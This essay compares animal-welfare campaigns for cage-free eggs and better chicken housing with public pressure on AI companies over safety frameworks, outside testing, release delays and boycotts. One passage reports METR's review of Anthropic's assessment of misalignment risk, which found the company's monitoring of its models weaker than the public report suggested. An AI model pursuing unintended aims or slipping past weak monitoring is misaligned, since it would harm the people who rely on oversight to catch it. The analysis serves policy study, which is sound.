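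The result at Ahold Delhaize, which owns several American supermarket chains, was more modest. In December 2024, the company delayed its 2025 cage-free deadline by seven years, to 2032. Advocates then made it a main target, and Faunalytics counts the campaign as a success because the company recommitted to going cage-free by 2032. The campaign seems to have won a firmer promise but not an earlier date.

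In all these cases, the trackers could tell what had happened by comparing the company's latest report with its written promise, which included a number and a date. Companies still broke their promises, but the clear terms let campaigners prove it and resume campaigning.

### The harder pledge

The Better Chicken Commitment shows how well companies keep promises when the terms are more complicated. A company that signs it must give meat chickens more space and better housing, use a less painful method of slaughter, switch to slower-growing breeds, and have a third party verify all this. According to Faunalytics, as of February 2026 companies had kept 6% of the commitments due by 2025 (35% in Europe and 1% in North America), and 76% of the companies with such deadlines had not publicly reported any progress.

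Cost alone does not obviously explain the difference between chicken and eggs. Faunalytics puts the extra cost of production at 6% to 22% for the chicken commitment and 8% to 19% or more for cage-free eggs. The chicken campaigns started about a decade later, so suppliers have had less time. The number of requirements also matters, because a company can make progress on the cheap ones and stop there. Many British companies have given their chickens more room while resisting the slower-growing breeds, which cost farmers the most. In the United States, nobody has good data on how much chicken meets the standard.

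The Netherlands is an exception. Its chicken industry has met the standard of the Dutch welfare label Beter Leven, which requires more than the Better Chicken Commitment. Faunalytics attributes this to cooperation along the whole supply chain. A complicated standard can therefore work, at least where companies across an industry cooperate and buyers can identify the products by a trusted label.

Asking an AI company for a safety framework is like asking for cage-free eggs in that anyone can see whether the company has published one. Unlike a cage-free barn, though, a published framework improves nothing until the company runs good tests and acts on the results. Testing and acting on the results are much more like the chicken commitment, because they have several parts, some far more expensive than others, and outsiders can't see most of the work. The chicken commitment at least spells out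 its five requirements and includes an audit.

Johnston also warned in 2023 that campaigns can reward companies for looking safe. A company under pressure will do the least it can to end the campaign, and if campaigners cannot tell good testing from bad, a well-designed document will be enough. He added that AI has no trusted body to certify the tests.

### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have already made voluntary promises, mostly to governments. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can do. Several commitments applied only to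 models "more powerful" overall than any then on the market, and the text gave no way to measure this.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments to grade what all 16 companies had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection, much as ChickenWatch lists a silent company as "Not Reporting". Because the scores measure disclosure, a company with excellent but undisclosed security could still come last.

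The next round of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more signed later. Each company was to choose its own thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below them.

The Midas Project set up a tracker for the Seoul commitments, the nearest thing AI has to ChickenWatch. It works well for checking deadlines and published documents. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. In May, The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline and that the draft covered only future models. xAI published the final version in August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12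 companies with published frameworks in 2025, compared with 20 signatories. That is 60%, close to the fulfilment rate for egg pledges in February 2026, but the two numbers are hardly comparable, because a fulfilled egg pledge means the company has changed what it buys.

Companies and their critics can dispute even whether a safety report came out on time. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without one. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. A short report appeared about three weeks after the release, and a fuller one later in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the protest group PauseAI, that accused Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring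 them. Both sides agreed on the dates but disagreed about whether a model that millions of people can use counts as released while its maker still calls it an experiment. The commitments did not define release precisely enough to settle this. Egg companies have used similar gaps, as IHG's "aligned" hotels show, but an AI company has many more terms to interpret.

An outsider can check whether a framework exists, when a report came out, which tests it describes, and whether the company has since changed the wording. But the company usually has to grant access before an outsider can check the things that determine how safe the model is: whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a danger, whether the company left out unwelcome results, and whether its safeguards work as described.

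METR had some of that access when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

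The public version of the risk report left out some examples that METR saw, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A campaigner with only the published report could have confirmed that it existed and was detailed, but would have overestimated the monitoring. A demand for outside review with access to the withheld material is therefore more useful than a demand for another document. The public can verify that a company gave reviewers access, and the reviewers can judge the tests. The company would still choose the reviewers and what they see, unless the demand specified both.

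## Whether pressure can outweigh the cost of giving in

AI companies have good reasons to refuse the most useful demands, such as outside review with access to unpublished tests. In his 2023 reply to Harris, Johnston reduced a company's choice to a rule. It gives in if

expected cost of resisting the campaign ≥ expected cost of meeting the ask

Resisting and giving in both have consequences beyond money. A company that resists can lose customers, staff, business partners and goodwill with regulators. One that meets the demand may earn good publicity, but it may also mark itself as an easy target. Johnston based the rule on his experience at The Humane League, not on data, and he acknowledged that executives sometimes act out of conscience. He still thought the rule explained most of the difference between companies that gave in and those that held out.

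### What eggs cost a food company

In mid-2025, cage-free eggs cost American farmers 19 cents more per dozen to produce than caged eggs, according to Bollard and Buckland. If farmers passed on exactly that difference, switching would cost a company that buys 100 million eggs a year about $1.6 million annually. For Aramark's 230 million eggs, it would cost about $3.6 million. This cost is limited, and a buyer can calculate it before committing to switch. Weeks of bad press could plausibly cost a national brand more than switching would.

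Grocers may have more to lose from dropping caged eggs than food-service companies do. At a Target in Chicago, the cheapest cage-free eggs cost $4.69 a dozen and the cheapest caged eggs $2.99, a gap of $1.70. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Bollard and Buckland infer that supermarkets take a larger margin on cage-free eggs where they can also sell cheaper caged eggs, though they checked only a few chains at one time. If they are right, a grocer that dropped caged eggs at those prices would lose $1.70 on every dozen cage-free eggs it already sells, although it could recover some of that on organic eggs. A canteen company has no such margin to lose. This may be one reason why Walmart, Kroger and Target backed away from their pledges while McDonald's and Starbucks kept theirs.

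The rule applies again at the deadline. Campaigners stop protesting once a company pledges, but the company still has to pay for cage-free eggs. Unless the threat of a campaign returns, breaking the pledge can become cheaper than keeping it.

### What a month costs an AI company

Suppose campaigners ask an AI company to hold back a new model for a month while outsiders test it. Anthropic's revenue can be used to estimate the cost roughly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. That is growth of about 47% in a quarter, or 13.6% a month. If the delay had pushed all of the company's revenue back by a month, third-quarter revenue would have been 17.0 ÷ 1.136, or about $15.0 billion. Anthropic would have lost $2 billion in revenue that quarter, more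 than a thousand times the egg buyer's yearly bill, and would have kept losing revenue for as long as it stayed a month behind.

This is only an illustration, and it probably overstates the ordinary cost of a delay, because customers would keep paying for the older models. If the late model accounted for a tenth of the growth, the loss would be about $200 million. The loss could also exceed $2 billion if customers moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there. Anthropic could survive either outcome, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But under Johnston's rule, a company that can afford a delay will still refuse it if the campaign threatens a smaller loss.

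### Harris's reply

Harris answered that a race also makes companies easier to hurt. Johnston had pointed out that Google went into "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, even though Google held more than 90% of the search market. Harris argued that if companies are so nervous about losing a few months, a campaign that threatens to delay one by that long has powerful leverage. Johnston partly accepted this, writing that he had become much less certain that no campaign could hurt an AI company enough to make it act.

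A little algebra shows how far the reply goes. Let V be what a month's lead is worth to the company. Meeting the ask would delay it by a months, and the campaign would set it back by c months, through distracted managers, departing staff and lost business. The campaign may also do some harm F that does not depend on the race, such as cancelled subscriptions. The company gives in if

cV + F ≥ aV

If F is small, the company gives in when the time the campaign wastes (c) is at least the time the ask takes (a). V cancels out, so raising the stakes of the race makes no difference. A campaign that wastes a week of the company's time can win an ask that takes three days, but not one that takes a month. If the ask takes more time than the campaign wastes, F has to make up the difference, which grows with V. Harris was right that high stakes do not by themselves defeat a campaign, but his reply doesn't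 show that c is ever larger than a for the asks that matter most.

Publishing the results of tests that a company already runs might take a few days of staff time. Delaying or stopping a model would cost much more. Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of its share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whether or not other companies do the same, but it will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

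OpenAI has also given in quickly when doing so didn't hurt its competitive position. In 2025 it withdrew an unpopular update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, after a week. Later that year it brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users who had grown attached to it (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Those users wanted a product they liked, not a safer one. Safety demands that wouldn't hurt a company's position may be just as winnable, but one such demand, publishing worrying test results, makes a model safer only if somebody acts on them.

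### Consumers

The only large test of consumer pressure on an AI company has been QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT. Activists started it over donations rather than safety, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The boycott grew rapidly at the end of February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude models and OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military networks.

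*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before on 28 February, the day of the deal. The figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. The app's daily American users fell by 13% that day, but it was a Saturday, and by Sunday the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the fall may have been the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. In April, uninstalls were still 132% above the previous year's level, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026).

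The organisers' participation figures are hard to interpret. Farrant (2026) explains in *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* that their early claim of more than 1.5 million participants counted people who had cancelled, signed up on the website or merely shared a boycott message. The organisers later raised the figure to 4.5 million in an interview, *Raving Against the Machine*.

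Even on generous assumptions, the boycott would have cost OpenAI less than a month's delay. *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (Frommer, 2026) reports that the average paying ChatGPT customer in the United States spent $22 in March. If all 1.5 million participants had paid that much each month and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost about $400 million. With 4.5 million participants, it would have lost about $1.2 billion. If a month's delay would cost OpenAI $2 billion, roughly its monthly revenue in early 2026, about 7.6 million paying customers would have to leave for a year to match it. That is 15% of the 50 million subscribers that *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports.

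Most of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay nothing, so losing them costs OpenAI little directly. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* pointed out that losing them may even lower the company's computing costs, although falling user numbers could worry its investors.

Paying customers switch easily, which helps a boycott start but may not help it last. Egan and colleagues found from American card payments that the four main AI providers kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers over a year. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that switching rose around major model releases, and *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that consumers increasingly treat the services as close substitutes. An angry subscriber can therefore leave without giving up much, but may come back for the next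 good model. A company that already replaces more than half its subscribers each year may also hardly notice a few per cent more leaving. Delay also puts a company at risk of losing customers, because they are most likely to switch when a rival releases a new model.

Claude gained from the dispute. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time on 2 March, and that its number of paying consumers grew by about 75% between January and June. The boycott does not explain all of this growth, since consumer spending on Claude had started to climb around the end of 2025. OpenAI still had about five times as many paid accounts in March.

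OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the Pentagon contract "opportunistic and sloppy". The boycott had evidently embarrassed the company, but it is much weaker evidence that consumers could force a delay, which was not QuitGPT's goal.

### Business customers, staff and investors

Johnston has noted that animal groups had their greatest success with food-service companies, which sell to institutions. These companies lose far more when a university or hospital moves a contract worth millions of dollars than when one diner stays away. Losing a bank or software firm as a customer could likewise hurt an AI company far more than losing one individual user. But universities cared about eggs partly because their students did, and campaigners would need to give business buyers a similar reason to care about safety tests. Harris suggested looking for companies with many other products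 to protect, such as Microsoft, which might be more vulnerable over its chatbot than OpenAI because a boycott could cover everything Microsoft sells.

Large customers can also press AI companies to drop limits on how their models are used. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it gave the military unrestricted access to Claude. The label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar government contractors from working with Anthropic, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Anthropic refused and won customers among the public, so keeping a limit can bring some commercial reward, but the company also faced a larger penalty than any campaign group could impose.

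Staff may have more leverage than either kind of customer, because an engineer who leaves can take scarce skills to a competitor. In the inequality, departures raise c directly. Campaigners would have to persuade staff without making them defensive, a risk Johnston raised in his 2024 appeal for funds. Even if staff are concerned, that may not be enough. The State of AI describes an employee, Coxon, who joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and then left. He called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors press ahead.

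Investors seem to have the least leverage over Anthropic. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its seven co-founders arranged to keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints most of the board, according to press reports quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Campaigners could still get publicity by buying a few thousand dollars of stock and filing a resolution, as egg campaigners did, but outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

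Shareholders might not want more caution anyway. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a public mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests this could lead some investors to value the stock less. But the founders' control protects them if they choose to spend money on safety against investors' wishes, which leaves campaigners with a handful of people to persuade.

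### What campaigns have won and provoked

The Midas Project chose Cognition as its first target because Johnston thought the start-up made risky systems, lagged far behind on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. Animal groups had also started small, targeting local restaurants that sold foie gras before working up to McDonald's. Critics replied that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so a victory there would do little about the most dangerous systems. Johnston largely agreed that the frontier developers mattered more, but he expected larger targets to take more effort to beat.

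Johnston's own rule would predict the weak record he later reported, since a group running on less than $25,000 could hardly do much damage to a company that resisted. The result is therefore poor evidence about what a well-funded campaign could do. But it does show that small groups face an awkward choice, because the companies they can afford to fight are the ones whose policies matter least.

OpenAI has served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on non-profit critics including The Midas Project, as Johnston discussed with the Future of Life Institute. The subpoenas suggest that OpenAI had begun to take these groups seriously. Dealing with lawyers also leaves a small staff less time for campaigning, so a rich AI company can make a campaign harder to continue instead of waiting it out as food companies could.

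Campaigners can also weaken their own threat. Johnston objected to a campaign whose adverts singled out AI companies' leaders for speaking openly about the danger of human extinction. He feared that leaders would say less, and that companies would stop publishing imperfect safety policies if those policies drew more criticism than publishing nothing. Egg campaigners usually praise a company that moves first, even if much of its supply chain is still cruel. This makes sense under the cost rule, because a company gains little by meeting a demand if the campaign continues anyway.

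### When rivals do not follow

A cage-free pledge is easy for competitors to match. Once Aramark and Compass Group had both promised to meet the Better Chicken Commitment, both faced higher costs and neither could undercut the other by much. Campaigners could then press the next company by pointing to its rivals. But if one AI company holds back a model for safety testing, a competitor has a reason to release its own model while the first company waits, and its potential gain grows with how much the first company gives up.

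Anthropic's own policy shows that this pressure can lead a company to drop a safety commitment. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, was released in September 2023. It committed Anthropic to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, according to a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

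Anthropic's stated reason was close to the doubters' argument. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that the company said some future safeguards might be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. According to the *Longitudinal review* by Anthropic Lies, a site hostile to the company, Anthropic also said that parts of its earlier theory of how to bring about change had not worked.

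The new policy kept some other obligations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a section on outside review of the company's risk reports, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Both were still there in version 3.4, from July. Anthropic made the pause promise voluntarily and presents itself as the safety-minded developer, but it still dropped the promise. A company that made the same promise only to end a campaign would probably hold to it less firmly.

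One way around the problem is a conditional pledge. A company could promise to hold each new model for a month of outside testing once its main rivals have promised the same. Signing would cost little at first. If the condition were met, every company would lose a month of sales, but none would fall behind the others, which is the consequence they would fear most. Campaigners would also know to press any company that refused, since one refusal would release all the rest.

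That last feature is also a weakness, because a single holdout can block the whole arrangement, and a developer outside the group could still exploit the delay. Companies that make a promise together may still fail to deliver. Canada's grocers made their cage-free promise jointly and were still far from keeping it as the deadline approached.

Competition law is a further obstacle. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

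The suit's allegations are unproven, but they give companies a reason, or an excuse, to avoid any pledge that depends on their rivals. Campaigners could ask each company separately, as they did with eggs, so that competitors don't have to negotiate with each other. A promise to delay products once rivals do the same might still look like coordination. A shared promise to publish test results would probably be easier to defend, since it doesn't keep products off the market. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators on what the law already allows.
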